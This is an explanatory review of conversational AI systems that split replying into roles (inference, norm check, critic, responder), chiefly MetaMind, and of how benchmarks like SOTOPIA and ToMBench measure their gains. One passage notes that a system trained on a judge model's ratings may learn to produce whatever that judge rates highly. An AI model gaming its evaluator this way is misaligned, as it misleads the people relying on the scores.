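# Planner, Critic and Responder Roles in Conversational AI and Whether They Improve Replies

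## What the roles are and how an improvement is measured

Nearly all current conversational AI systems produce their replies with a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the simplest design, the model writes the reply in one pass. Some researchers instead divide the work among several roles: one infers what the person thinks or feels, one plans what the reply should achieve, one checks the result against social or professional norms, and one writes the reply the person reads.

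Dividing the work among roles is appealing because people often mean more than they say, and a model that answers at once may answer only the literal words. It is harder to establish whether the division itself helps, because a system with four roles generates more text per reply than a system with one, and its designers have usually put more thought into its prompts. Either difference could improve the replies without the division.

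### Prompted calls and "agents"

A prompt is the text a developer sends to a language model, and a call is one round of sending a prompt and getting text back. For a chatbot, the prompt typically contains standing instructions (the "system message"), the conversation so far and the person's newest message. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each prompt must include everything that should influence the reply, including the chatbot's own earlier replies.

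A developer can therefore get very different behaviour out of one model by changing the instructions. Papers usually call each combination of model and instructions an "agent", though the agents are often a single program given different instructions. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (Wu and Markchom, 2026) distinguishes systems that assign a different model to each agent from systems that run one shared model under several task-specific prompts. Agents that share a model have the same knowledge and blind spots, and differ only in the text they receive. "Role" is a plainer word for the job each agent does, and the "backbone model" is the model underneath.

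Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that a role's name does little by itself, because a label such as "caregiver" doesn't specify how to interpret a situation or settle a trade-off. They want each role to come with a written description of its goals, values and boundaries, but they ran no experiments. If they are right, some of the apparent benefit of a role may come from the longer description, which a developer could also put in a single prompt.

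### One message, handled two ways

Five roles recur in these systems, though few systems have all five. Mental-state inference produces a mental-state hypothesis, which is a written guess about what the other person believes, wants, intends or feels. Psychologists call the human ability to do this theory of mind. A planner chooses a goal, a strategy or a next move before any text is written. A responder writes the text that the user sees. A critic scores a draft, and may veto it or send it back. A norm check is a critic that applies a set of rules, such as the professional limits on what a counsellor may say, though some designs use it to check the hypothesis instead of the draft.

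*MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system with three roles, uses the remark "work has been exhausting lately" as an example of a message that may express burnout, frustration or a wish for empathy. Suppose the writer mentioned ten messages earlier that their only colleague had quit. In a single call, the model receives the instructions, the whole conversation and the remark, and returns a reply, perhaps sympathy followed by a suggestion to take a few days off. Any guess about the person's state is only implied by the reply's wording.

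With three roles, the same backbone model runs at least three times. The first call might return two hypotheses, "the person is suffering from burnout" and "the person feels overloaded and wants acknowledgement more than advice". The norm check receives both, along with a rule against diagnosing people, and softens the burnout hypothesis. A selection step keeps the hypothesis about acknowledgement. The responder then uses it to write "That sounds draining. What has been taking the most out of you?" The wording of these outputs is invented, but the inputs in the table follow the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published.

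| Role | Text it receives | Text it passes on | Text it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state inference | The message, the earlier conversation, stored notes about the person | Several hypotheses | The rules |
| Norm check, when rewriting | One hypothesis and the relevant rules | A revised hypothesis | The conversation, except what the hypothesis repeats |
| Responder | The chosen hypothesis, the stored notes, the message | The reply | The earlier conversation, the rejected hypotheses, the rules |

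The right-hand column matters because the responder receives the information that the colleague has quit only if the hypothesis or the notes include it. Otherwise, it could suggest handing some work to a colleague. A critic that receives the full conversation, as MetaMind's final check does, could catch that mistake. In systems with a planner, the planner would come just before the responder and pass on an instruction such as "acknowledge first, no advice yet".

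### Where the division came from

Dialogue systems split the work of replying into stages before large language models existed. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes the usual design for task-oriented systems, such as restaurant finders: one module parses the user's sentence, another tracks what the user has asked for, a policy module picks the next action, and a last module puts that action into words. The modules exchanged messages that were closer to code than to prose. In an example from *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022), the tracked state is inform(cuisine=Italian; time=dinner) and the policy module answers with request(price_range), which the wording module turns into a question. The policy module corresponds to a planner and the wording module to a responder.

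*Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) describes those pipelines as chains of independently trained models, each feeding its output to the next. The work had to be divided because a module that parsed sentences could not also write them. A modern backbone model can do every job in the chain, so it makes sense to ask what purpose the chain still serves.

An older approach limits what a role receives. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bargaining system that reduced an offer of $15 to the code propose(price=15). The module that chose the next move received only such codes, while the modules that parsed and wrote sentences had the full dialogue. This restriction lowered the risk that the system's behaviour would degenerate during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

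In 2023, *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, introduced role-play between copies of one language model. A person supplied an idea and two job titles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, given the trader's system message, acted as planner and issued instructions one at a time. Another copy, given the programmer's, carried them out. A critic could be added to choose between proposals. However, the programmer sometimes began giving orders and the trader followed them, and sometimes the two got stuck thanking each other, so the system messages include the command "Never flip roles!"

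Human raters preferred CAMEL's solutions to a single answer from GPT-3.5-turbo by 76.3% to 10.4%, with the rest draws, and GPT-4 as grader preferred them by 73% to 23%. However, CAMEL's solutions came from a dialogue of up to forty messages, which GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, then condensed into a final solution. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the two roles contributed to the improvement.

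*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated a simulated town with 25 characters, each starting from a one-paragraph description and all running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Separate prompts had the model rate the importance of each memory from 1 to 10, draw general conclusions from recent memories (reflection), and plan the character's day. The researchers then interviewed versions of the characters that lacked memory, reflection or planning, and found that each component made the behaviour more believable. This kind of test, called an ablation, removes one part of a system to see how much the result changes, and it has since become the standard evidence that a role is worth including.

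### SOTOPIA and its judge

Much of the later work relies on the test in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which two AI characters with private goals hold a conversation that is then graded. In one scenario, a chair is on sale for $100, and the buyer wants to pay $80 while the seller wants to get $90. Each character sees the scenario, its own profile and its own goal, but never the other's goal. Friends, relatives and partners also see each other's profiles, except for secrets, but strangers don't. The characters can speak, gesture or act, and a conversation lasts at most 20 turns. There are 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, making 450 tasks, which later papers call the "all" set.

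Zhou and colleagues graded the conversations with a judge model, a language model that receives the finished conversation and the scoring instructions and returns a number with a short rationale. They used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its scores with those of human raters on 200 conversations. The last column gives the correlation for characters played by models, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

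| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Money and material gains or losses | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the profile | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 |
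| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Leaks of what the character wanted to hide | 0.22 |

As a judge, GPT-4 is a fair substitute for human raters on goals but a poor one on norms. It often scored social rules and secrets higher than the human raters did. The four models in the original study also averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 on social rules, on a scale that goes down to −10, so norm checks, one of the main roles in this field, had almost no room to show an improvement.

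"Overall" scores also need care, because those from different papers are often not on the same scale. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) averages all seven dimensions. With the ranges above, that average can run from −30/7 to 40/7, but *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives −25/7 to 45/7, which does not fit the original ranges. Zhang and colleagues rescale each dimension before averaging. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) averages only relationship, knowledge and goal completion.

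Zhou and colleagues also made a "hard" set from the 20 tasks that were most difficult for GPT-4. On these tasks, people scored about 6 on goal completion and used 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 and used 45.5. Hwang and colleagues' version has 14 scenarios with five pairs each, or 70 conversations. They run it in self-play, where the same system plays both characters, and report the average of the two scores. A gain in self-play can come from a more skilful speaker or a more accommodating partner, and readers cannot tell which from the average. The partner does matter, as Zhou and colleagues found that a weak model lowered the score of the stronger one it talked to.

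A judge model carries a further risk when it is also used to train the system being tested, because the system may learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal. Hwang and colleagues used separate judges, with one of Google's Gemini models scoring the training conversations and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scoring the test. The test judge's goal scores had a standard deviation of only 0.13 points across three runs, so the measurement is repeatable, but this is no evidence that people would agree with it.

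### ToMBench

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the inference step on its own, using 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English that cover eight tasks from psychology and 31 abilities. The researchers wrote the stories from scratch because models may have seen the published psychological tests during training. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, and the model has to choose which of four explanations accounts for why Mike might feel guilty instead of proud. A program can mark the answers, so no judge model is needed.

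Chen and colleagues found that twenty graduate students answered about 86% of the questions correctly, averaged across abilities, while the best GPT-4 result was about 75%. Zhang and colleagues later measured OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, at 90.3% with no added roles, which leaves little room for added roles to improve a strong model's score. Chen and colleagues also devised a stricter count, in which one wrong answer fails the whole story. Under it, every model's score fell by at least 20 points and the students' by 13.6, so some of the correct answers had come without a full grasp of the situation.

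The larger limitation is that ToMBench does not ask systems to write replies. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that recognising a mental state in a test question does not guarantee acting on it in conversation. A higher score is evidence that a system infers mental states better, but it is little evidence that users get better replies.

### Four comparisons

To credit role division with an improvement, a researcher has to rule out the other things that changed along with it. The usual starting point is a single-model baseline, in which the same backbone model answers a plain prompt in one call. Comparing the divided system with this baseline shows whether the whole system gives better replies, but not why, since it has better instructions, more computation and separate roles.

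A stricter test puts the same steps into one prompt, so the model infers what the person feels, chooses an approach, checks it against the same rules and writes the reply in a single call. If separate roles still do better, the improvement comes from something about the separation, such as withholding text from a role or giving the critic a draft without the reasoning that led to it. Many papers use a looser comparison, a prompt that only tells the model to reason step by step. Chen and colleagues found that this instruction almost never raised ToMBench scores and sometimes lowered them, so doing better than it is little evidence that separate roles would do better than a prompt that spells out the right steps.

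An evaluation also needs to control for computation. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget caps how many a system may generate while reasoning. MetaMind considers six hypotheses for a single message and allows up to three revisions of the reply, so it uses many times as many tokens as a plain prompt. A fair comparison would give the plain prompt the same budget, which the model could use to reason at greater length or to write several drafts and keep the best one.

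The remaining comparison is with a larger model, and it may matter most to whoever pays for the system. Several calls to a small model take money and time that could have gone to one call to a better model. The gain from a better model can be large. On ToMBench's English questions, with plain prompts, moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 raised the average across abilities from 58.7% to 74.8%. A divided system that gains five points on the weaker model may therefore be a poor purchase.

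Ablations can expose a role that does nothing, but they do not replace any of these comparisons. Wu and Markchom tested a system that answers questions about cartoons, with one role describing the picture, one answering and one criticising, all on the same backbone model. Removing the critic lowered accuracy from 83.75% to 83.13% on one set of questions and left it unchanged at 88.19% on another. When an ablation does show a drop, the cause is unclear, because deleting a role also deletes its instructions and the computation it used.

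## How MetaMind separates mental states, norms and the reply

MetaMind uses one backbone model for all three of its roles. Zhang and colleagues presented it as a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They published the prompts, the formulas and test results with each stage removed, so readers can follow one message through the system, estimate how much computation a reply takes, and check how much of the improvement could come from the separate roles.

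### From a message to several hypotheses

MetaMind stores notes on the user's preferences and recurring emotions, called "social memory", and updates them after each turn. In one published example, MetaMind plays a friend who suggests short morning runs, and the user answers that they would love more energy but have no time to exercise in the mornings.

The inference role, which Zhang and colleagues call the Theory-of-Mind Agent, works through four prompts. It lists three to five everyday explanations of what the person might need but hasn't said, compares an explanation with the social memory, and classifies the mental state as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought. Finally, it writes k hypotheses, where the developer chooses k, and gives the evidence for each. The last prompt specifies a mix of types so that the system doesn't settle on one interpretation too early.

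For the remark about exercise, this role produced three hypotheses: the user doubts their discipline, wants an easy trigger to get started, or feels overwhelmed by their schedule.

### Revising the hypotheses under norms

The norm-checking role, called the Moral Agent, rewrites each hypothesis to fit cultural norms, ethical constraints and what people expect of someone in a given position. For instance, if the inference role's hypothesis is that someone has a romantic intention in a professional conversation, the Moral Agent reinterprets it as a joke or a misunderstanding.

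Applying a norm to the hypothesis can make it less accurate, because the hypothesis is supposed to describe what the other person means, and people sometimes mean inappropriate things. If a colleague really is flirting, the revision makes the hypothesis more polite but less accurate, and the responder receives only the revised version. Norms govern what the system may say, so the same rule could be applied to the draft reply instead, which would keep the reply professional without distorting the hypothesis.

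In the exercise example, the rules were to offer something that takes at most ten minutes, stress the immediate gain in energy, and avoid pressuring the user. Only the rule about pressure resembles a norm. The other two specify what the reply should achieve, which is a planner's job. They also fit the revised hypothesis that the user thinks of exercise as long sessions that don't fit into a morning. MetaMind has no separate planner, but its norm role seems to do much of the planning, so an ablation that removes this role also removes that planning.

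### Choosing one hypothesis

MetaMind then scores each revised hypothesis h and keeps the one with the highest score:

score(h) = λ · P(h | context) + (1 − λ) · log [ P(h | context) / P(h) ]

"Context" means the message, the conversation and the social memory. P(h | context) is the probability the language model assigns to the hypothesis given the context, and P(h) is the probability without it. The first term rewards plausible hypotheses, and the second rewards those that the context makes more likely, which penalises guesses that would fit almost anyone. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Zhang and colleagues use 0.6.

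Some models don't expose probabilities, so MetaMind prompts them to rate each hypothesis as "high", "mid" or "low" and converts the rating to a number. The published algorithm gives 0.9 as an example value for high, and this example assumes 0.5 for mid and 0.1 for low. "The user is tired" might rate high both with and without the context, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × log 1 = 0.54. "The user thinks exercise has to take an hour" might rate mid with the context and low without it, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × log 5 = 0.94. The more specific hypothesis scores higher despite its lower plausibility rating. This helps the system avoid bland replies, but also makes it more likely to act on a guess that may be wrong.

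The formula behaves differently for models that expose probabilities, because MetaMind multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the hypothesis. If a two-sentence hypothesis has 40 tokens with an average probability of one in three, the product is about 10⁻¹⁹. The plausibility term then contributes almost nothing, so any λ below 1 gives the same ranking.

Zhang and colleagues say in their conference slides that λ also weighs social appropriateness. However, neither term includes the norm rules, so the rules can influence the choice only through the rewording of the hypotheses.

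### Writing and scoring the reply

In the exercise example, the Response Agent, which writes the reply, suggested a ten-minute jog right after waking up. A validation prompt then scores the draft:

utility = β · empathy + (1 − β) · coherence

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.8. Each half has two parts, so the final score breaks down as follows.

| What the check looks for | Share of the final score |
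|---|---|
| Taking the person's perspective, including phrases such as "I understand" and use of their stored preferences | 48% |
| Matching the person's emotion | 32% |
| Continuity with the earlier conversation | 10% |
| Agreement with the chosen hypothesis | 10% |

The system revises a draft that scores below 0.9, up to three times. This check receives the whole conversation, but with these weights, a draft that ignores or contradicts what was said earlier loses at most 0.1. It could still score exactly 0.9 and pass if it got full marks for everything else.

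The revisions can still improve a reply. In another published conversation, a friend offers money to the character that MetaMind plays. The first draft thanks the friend and changes the subject, and it scores 0.82. The second scores 0.84. The third, which scores 0.92, thanks the friend, declines, and asks for help with budgeting ideas. However, the system doesn't apply its threshold consistently. It withheld the second draft here but sent the reply about jogging, which had the same score.

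### What one reply costs

Zhang and colleagues use k = 6 in all their experiments. The table gives an estimate of how many model calls this requires, based on the published prompts and algorithm.

| Step | Estimated calls at k = 6 |
|---|---|
| Interpret the message, consult the memory, classify the mental state, write the hypotheses | 4 |
| Revise each hypothesis | 6 |
| Rate each hypothesis with and without the context | 12 |
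| Write the reply and score it | 2 |
| Total if the first draft passes | 24 |

With three revisions, the estimate rises to 30 calls if the system only rewrites and rescores the reply, and to 96 if every revision repeats the whole process, compared with one call for a plain prompt. The published conversations suggest that the whole process repeats, since each round has new hypotheses and new rules. Combining several steps into one call could lower the count, while revising each hypothesis separately for each kind of norm could raise it.

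### The reported results

The main experiments run MetaMind on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the plain model, step-by-step prompting and several scaffolds, which are systems that add extra prompts and memory to a model. Two of the paper's averages don't match the individual scores, so the table gives the recalculated figures with the printed ones in brackets.

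| Test | Plain GPT-4 | Best rival scaffold | MetaMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench, averaged over six abilities | 74.8 | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| ToMBench, averaged over eight tasks | 73.8 (71.5) | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| STSS | 39.4 | 54.4 | 73.9 |
| SOTOPIA, overall | 3.31 | not tested | 3.92 (4.10) |

Among the abilities ToMBench tests, MetaMind improved most on questions about what a character knows, raising the score from 52.1 to 68.2. This category accounts for almost half of the total gain. Step-by-step prompting alone raised that score to 60.4 but lowered the overall average. MetaMind didn't improve the score on questions about intentions, which went from 84.7 to 84.3.

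The paper claims a gain of 9 points when results are grouped by task. The eight scores for plain GPT-4 average 73.8, not the printed 71.5, so the actual gain is 6.7 points.

STSS (Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation) takes place in the simulated town that Park and colleagues built for *Generative Agents*. Characters have to complete tasks with other characters, such as arranging an appointment or inviting companions, and the benchmark scores outcomes such as how many guests turn up. Of these tests, STSS comes closest to measuring what a system achieves, and it shows MetaMind's largest gain. The abstract gives the improvement as 35.7%, but the table shows 34.5 percentage points.

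Two categories in which plain GPT-4 scored almost nothing account for 62% of that gain. On appointments, GPT-4 scored 1.2 and MetaMind 65.0, and on inviting companions, GPT-4 scored 2.3 and MetaMind 67.1. Every rival scaffold also did far better than plain GPT-4 in both, scoring between 18 and 42, which suggests that the plain model lacked something basic that any scaffold provides. The comparison with the best rival is more informative. MetaMind beat TDP, a planning method from the makers of STSS, by 19.5 points and scored higher in every category. However, the test has only 30 episodes, five per category, so a few lucky episodes could change a category score a lot.

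On SOTOPIA, the largest changes were in relationship, which rose from 1.94 to 3.54, and goal completion, from 7.62 to 8.71. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of rescaled dimensions, but the 3.31 for GPT-4 is the plain average of its seven scores. The same calculation for MetaMind gives 3.92, which reduces the improvement from 0.79 to 0.61. GPT-4 was also the judge, and MetaMind's internal check used GPT-4 to screen drafts, so the system may have been selecting for replies that GPT-4 rates highly.

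MetaMind also scored 96.6% on SocialIQA, a 2019 multiple-choice test of everyday social reasoning on which people score 86.9%. Zhang and colleagues give this result little weight because the questions may have been in the models' training data. Scoring almost ten points higher than people also means that MetaMind agreed with the answer key on questions where people often don't, which isn't clearly a sign of better social understanding.

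### The blind ranking

Experts ranked anonymous responses to 120 social reasoning cases from MetaMind running on GPT-4 and from two newer models without added roles, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They ranked MetaMind first in 81 cases (67.5%), DeepSeek-R1 in 24 (20%) and GPT-4.5 in 15 (12.5%).

This is one of the stronger results in the paper because it compares adding roles with using a better model, which is the choice a developer faces. However, the experts ranked the responses on clarity, depth and scientific rigour. Those criteria suit an analysis of a social situation better than a reply to a friend, and a system that makes two dozen calls to work on hypotheses has an obvious advantage in depth. The ranking also left out plain GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much the roles added to that model.

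### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues removed each stage in turn and conclude that every one is necessary. The SOTOPIA column below again uses recalculated averages.

| Version | ToMBench, eight tasks | STSS | SOTOPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaMind | 80.5 | 73.9 | 3.92 |
| Without mental-state reasoning | 77.9 | 68.3 | 3.44 |
| Without norm revision | 76.7 | 70.5 | 3.82 |
| Without the final check | 79.1 | 57.8 | 3.63 |
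| Without social memory | 75.4 | 63.9 | 3.81 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 73.8 | 39.4 | 3.31 |

Removing any stage lowers every score, but which stage matters most depends on the test. The final check clearly matters most on STSS, where removing it shrinks MetaMind's lead over TDP from 19.5 points to 3.4. It is also the easiest part to add to an ordinary chatbot, which could write a draft, score it against the same criteria and try again. Zhang and colleagues didn't test plain GPT-4 with this loop, so that setup might provide most of MetaMind's advantage over the best rival without separate roles for mental states and norms.

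The results for the norm role are harder to interpret. On SOTOPIA, where plain models already lose almost no points for breaking social rules, MetaMind scored a perfect 0.00 on that dimension both with and without the norm role. Removing the role lowered the score on ToMBench's false-belief questions by two points, but these questions typically ask where a character will look for an object that someone has moved, which has nothing to do with norms. The role probably helps because it makes the model reconsider its hypotheses, and a generic instruction to do so might work as well.

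Removing social memory lowered the ToMBench score by 5.1 points, more than removing any stage did. This is surprising because each ToMBench story stands alone, so there is no history with the person to remember. The memory's contents must have come from the story itself, so the memory may have worked as extra notes on the story, which a single model call could also write.

### Settings chosen on the test questions

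Zhang and colleagues tested 112,211 combinations of k, λ and β with GPT-4 on ToMBench and fixed the final settings near the most accurate combination. They then reported results on the same benchmark, so some of the reported gain on ToMBench may come from settings that happen to suit its questions. The usual precaution is to choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

The best accuracy for each number of hypotheses shows how much depends on the choice.

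| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.0 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 67.2 | 58.7 | 50.3 |

Plain GPT-4 scored 74.8. MetaMind beats it clearly at k = 6 and by less than a point at k = 5 and k = 7. With any other number of hypotheses, the extra roles lower GPT-4's accuracy, often by a lot. With a single hypothesis, which a developer might well use in a simple version, accuracy is 30 points below plain GPT-4's.

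The low scores at small k may be related to the multiple-choice format. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reasoned about a question before seeing the answer options. This didn't help on ToMBench, and errors often occurred when the model's reasoning had gone in a direction that none of the options covered. A few early hypotheses could narrow MetaMind's reasoning in the same way, but that would not explain why accuracy falls again above six. The scores at 8, 9 and 10 hypotheses are also identical to those at 4, 3 and 2 respectively, which is unusual for measured accuracies.

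The figure for k = 0 is also hard to reconcile with the ablation. Accuracy falls to 42.0% with no hypotheses, but removing mental-state reasoning lowers it by only 2.6 points on the same benchmark. The two tests presumably remove different things. The ablation may leave the later roles with some unstructured guess, while k = 0 leaves them with nothing. If so, the ablation measures how much the detailed four-step inference improves on a simpler guess, and it provides little evidence about whether a separate inference role is worth having.

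The other benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because Zhang and colleagues didn't tune on them. But they chose β, which sets how much empathy counts in a reply, based on the system's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so there is little reason to expect that value to be best for conversation.

### The missing comparison at equal computation

None of the comparisons gave the competing systems the same token budget as MetaMind. The step-by-step baseline came closest, sampling five lines of reasoning and taking the majority answer, but that is still about a fifth of the calls MetaMind needs for a first draft. Some of the rival scaffolds also fit the task poorly. Hypothetical Minds came with settings trained on a stag-hunting game, and ToM2C is a system for cooperative navigation that Zhang and colleagues adapted with a sentence template.

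There is some evidence that computation alone doesn't explain the gain on ToMBench. Gong and colleagues varied how much reasoning OpenAI's reasoning models did before answering and found almost no effect on their ToMBench scores. On HiToM, which tests longer chains of beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, more reasoning lowered o3's accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. But these experiments tested longer reasoning in a single call, while MetaMind uses its computation to generate several candidates and choose among them.

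*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) includes the kind of control that MetaMind lacks. It tests how well characters in a conversation share useful information while protecting private information. In one method, the model keeps structured notes on what the other characters believe. In the control, the notes have the same structure, token budget and update schedule but cover the character's own plans. With GPT-4o, the combined score for managing information was 0.133 for the plain model, 0.329 with notes on the character's own plans and 0.402 with notes on others' beliefs. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without modelling others' beliefs, and the remaining quarter is evidence that modelling them helps. A similar control for MetaMind would replace the hypotheses about the user with an equal amount of other structured reasoning.

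### Weaker and stronger backbone models

Zhang and colleagues also ran MetaMind on ToMBench with 16 backbone models. The average score rose from 63.8 to 68.6, and gains ranged from 1.2 points for Mistral's 8x7B model to 10.2 for ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest model in the set. MetaMind improved all 16 models, which is a point in its favour, particularly as the settings came from GPT-4 alone.

Switching to a better model usually raised the score more than adding MetaMind did. GPT-3.5-turbo with MetaMind scored 65.1, well below GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 with MetaMind scored 81.0, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 alone (81.4) and well below o3 alone (90.3).

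The paper's two sets of results for the strongest models mostly disagree. The table below shows both, along with the plain scores that Gong and colleagues measured independently.

| Model | Summary table, plain → MetaMind | Full table, plain → MetaMind | Plain, Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.7 → 81.0 | 66.7 → 70.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0 → 88.6 | 81.4 → 83.6 | 80.1 |
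| OpenAI o1 | 88.6 → 90.3 | 86.5 → 88.6 | not tested |
| OpenAI o3 | 90.3 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 92.2 | 81.8 |

The scores that the summary table gives for plain Claude and o1 appear in the full table as their scores with MetaMind. The full table is more reliable because its averages match the individual scores it lists. The discrepancy matters most for Claude, whose gain from MetaMind is 10.3 points in the summary table but 4.0 in the full table.

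MetaMind raised o3's score by 1.9 points, removing about a fifth of its errors, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. But Gong and colleagues measured plain o3 at 81.8, which is 8.5 points lower than Zhang and colleagues' figure. Gong's team also measured plain DeepSeek-V3 at 76.3, above the 72.7 that Zhang's team reports for the same model with MetaMind. The two teams may have averaged the questions differently or used different settings. A gain of two points is not much to rely on when such choices can change a plain model's score by eight.

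The abstract also says that MetaMind lets language models match human performance on key theory-of-mind tasks for the first time. But o1 and o3 without MetaMind already scored above the human average of 86.1.

### An outside test in emotional support

All the results described so far come from MetaMind's own designers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used MetaMind as a baseline for their system, UKA, in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*. Emotional support is a good test for MetaMind because people seeking support often don't say what they need.

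The experiments used four backbone models and three benchmarks. On ESConv and ExTES, GPT-4o played the person seeking support and judged after each turn whether the problem had been solved. The score is the share of 195 conversations that succeeded within eight turns. On Sentient Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark with 80 test conversations, DeepSeek-V3 played the person, who may be guarded, passive or hostile, and tracked their emotional state. The emotion score starts at 40 and can rise to 100. The plain prompt was an instruction to act as a psychological assistant with ten years' experience.

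| Backbone model | ESConv success (%), plain → MetaMind | ExTES success (%), plain → MetaMind | Sentient Eval score, plain → MetaMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6 → 33.8 | 51.0 → 53.3 | 28.5 → 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.2 → 39.6 | 35.7 → 55.1 | 25.4 → 26.9 |
| Seed-1.6-36B | 21.5 → 24.3 | 68.8 → 73.9 | 59.2 → 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.6 → 38.2 | 52.9 → 55.5 | 63.4 → 69.9 |

MetaMind beat the plain prompt in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the improvements are small. On ESConv, the average across the four models rose by only half a point. With 195 conversations per test, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points between two success rates. Only one of the eight differences on ESConv and ExTES is much larger than that, a gain of 19.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B on ExTES, where the plain prompt did unusually badly.

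The larger gains on Sentient Eval may depend on which model simulates the user. With Seed-1.6-36B as the backbone and DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user, MetaMind raised the score from 59.2 to 70.2. When Xu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Claude Opus 4.6, MetaMind scored 49.0 and the plain prompt 50.2. They also rated the simulated users' emotions on ESConv, where MetaMind again scored slightly lower than the plain prompt, with 0.493 against 0.504 at the end of the conversation and an average of 0.245 against 0.260 during it.

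This test also has weaknesses. Xu and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing best, and they tested what they call a lightweight reimplementation of MetaMind. They also changed it to carry hypotheses over from one turn to the next, where the original infers them afresh. The full system might have done better. However, they didn't equalise computation, and MetaMind needs more of it than a plain prompt, so its small lead is less impressive.

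PRINCIPLES, a simpler approach, did slightly better than MetaMind. It collects short pieces of advice from practice conversations, such as what to do when a person rejects help, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The version that Xu and colleagues tested beat MetaMind in seven of the twelve comparisons. UKA, which beat MetaMind in all twelve, combines such advice with hypotheses about the user. In UKA's ablation on Sentient Eval, removing the stored advice lowered the score from 82.9 to 70.5, while removing the modelling of the user's needs lowered it only to 79.2. When the researchers kept the hypotheses but ranked candidate replies by the model's confidence instead of by how differently users with different needs would react, the score was 82.5. In these conversations, useful advice in the prompt seems to have helped more than a better guess about the person's mind.

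MetaMind gained 11 points with Seed-1.6-36B on Sentient Eval, but no people judged its replies in this study. People did compare UKA with the plain prompt. UKA scored 13.8 points higher than the plain prompt with the same model and benchmark, but won only 45% of 40 blind comparisons between pairs of conversations, so a higher automatic score may not mean that people prefer the replies.

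## How ToMAgent writes down mental states before each reply

A model can correctly infer what a person believes and then ignore the inference when it answers the next question. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) measured this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary is in the supermarket, where she picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips in it and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay or report it. It is then told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

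Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Some of the results come from a later version of the paper that added newer models.

| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
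| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must be making the same mistake repeatedly. It seems to judge characters by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Using step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour doesn't know the snake is there.

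### Why a reminder helps

Gu and colleagues then added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt for the other two questions. This is a small division of roles, in which one call infers the mental state and another uses it. When predicting the next action, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. Telling the models to think step by step raised these scores only to 62.8% and 77.2%, and a system message about considering everyone's mental state made almost no difference. Adding the awareness question and answer helped less reliably with judgement, where Claude reached 84.1% but GPT-4o only 42.2%.

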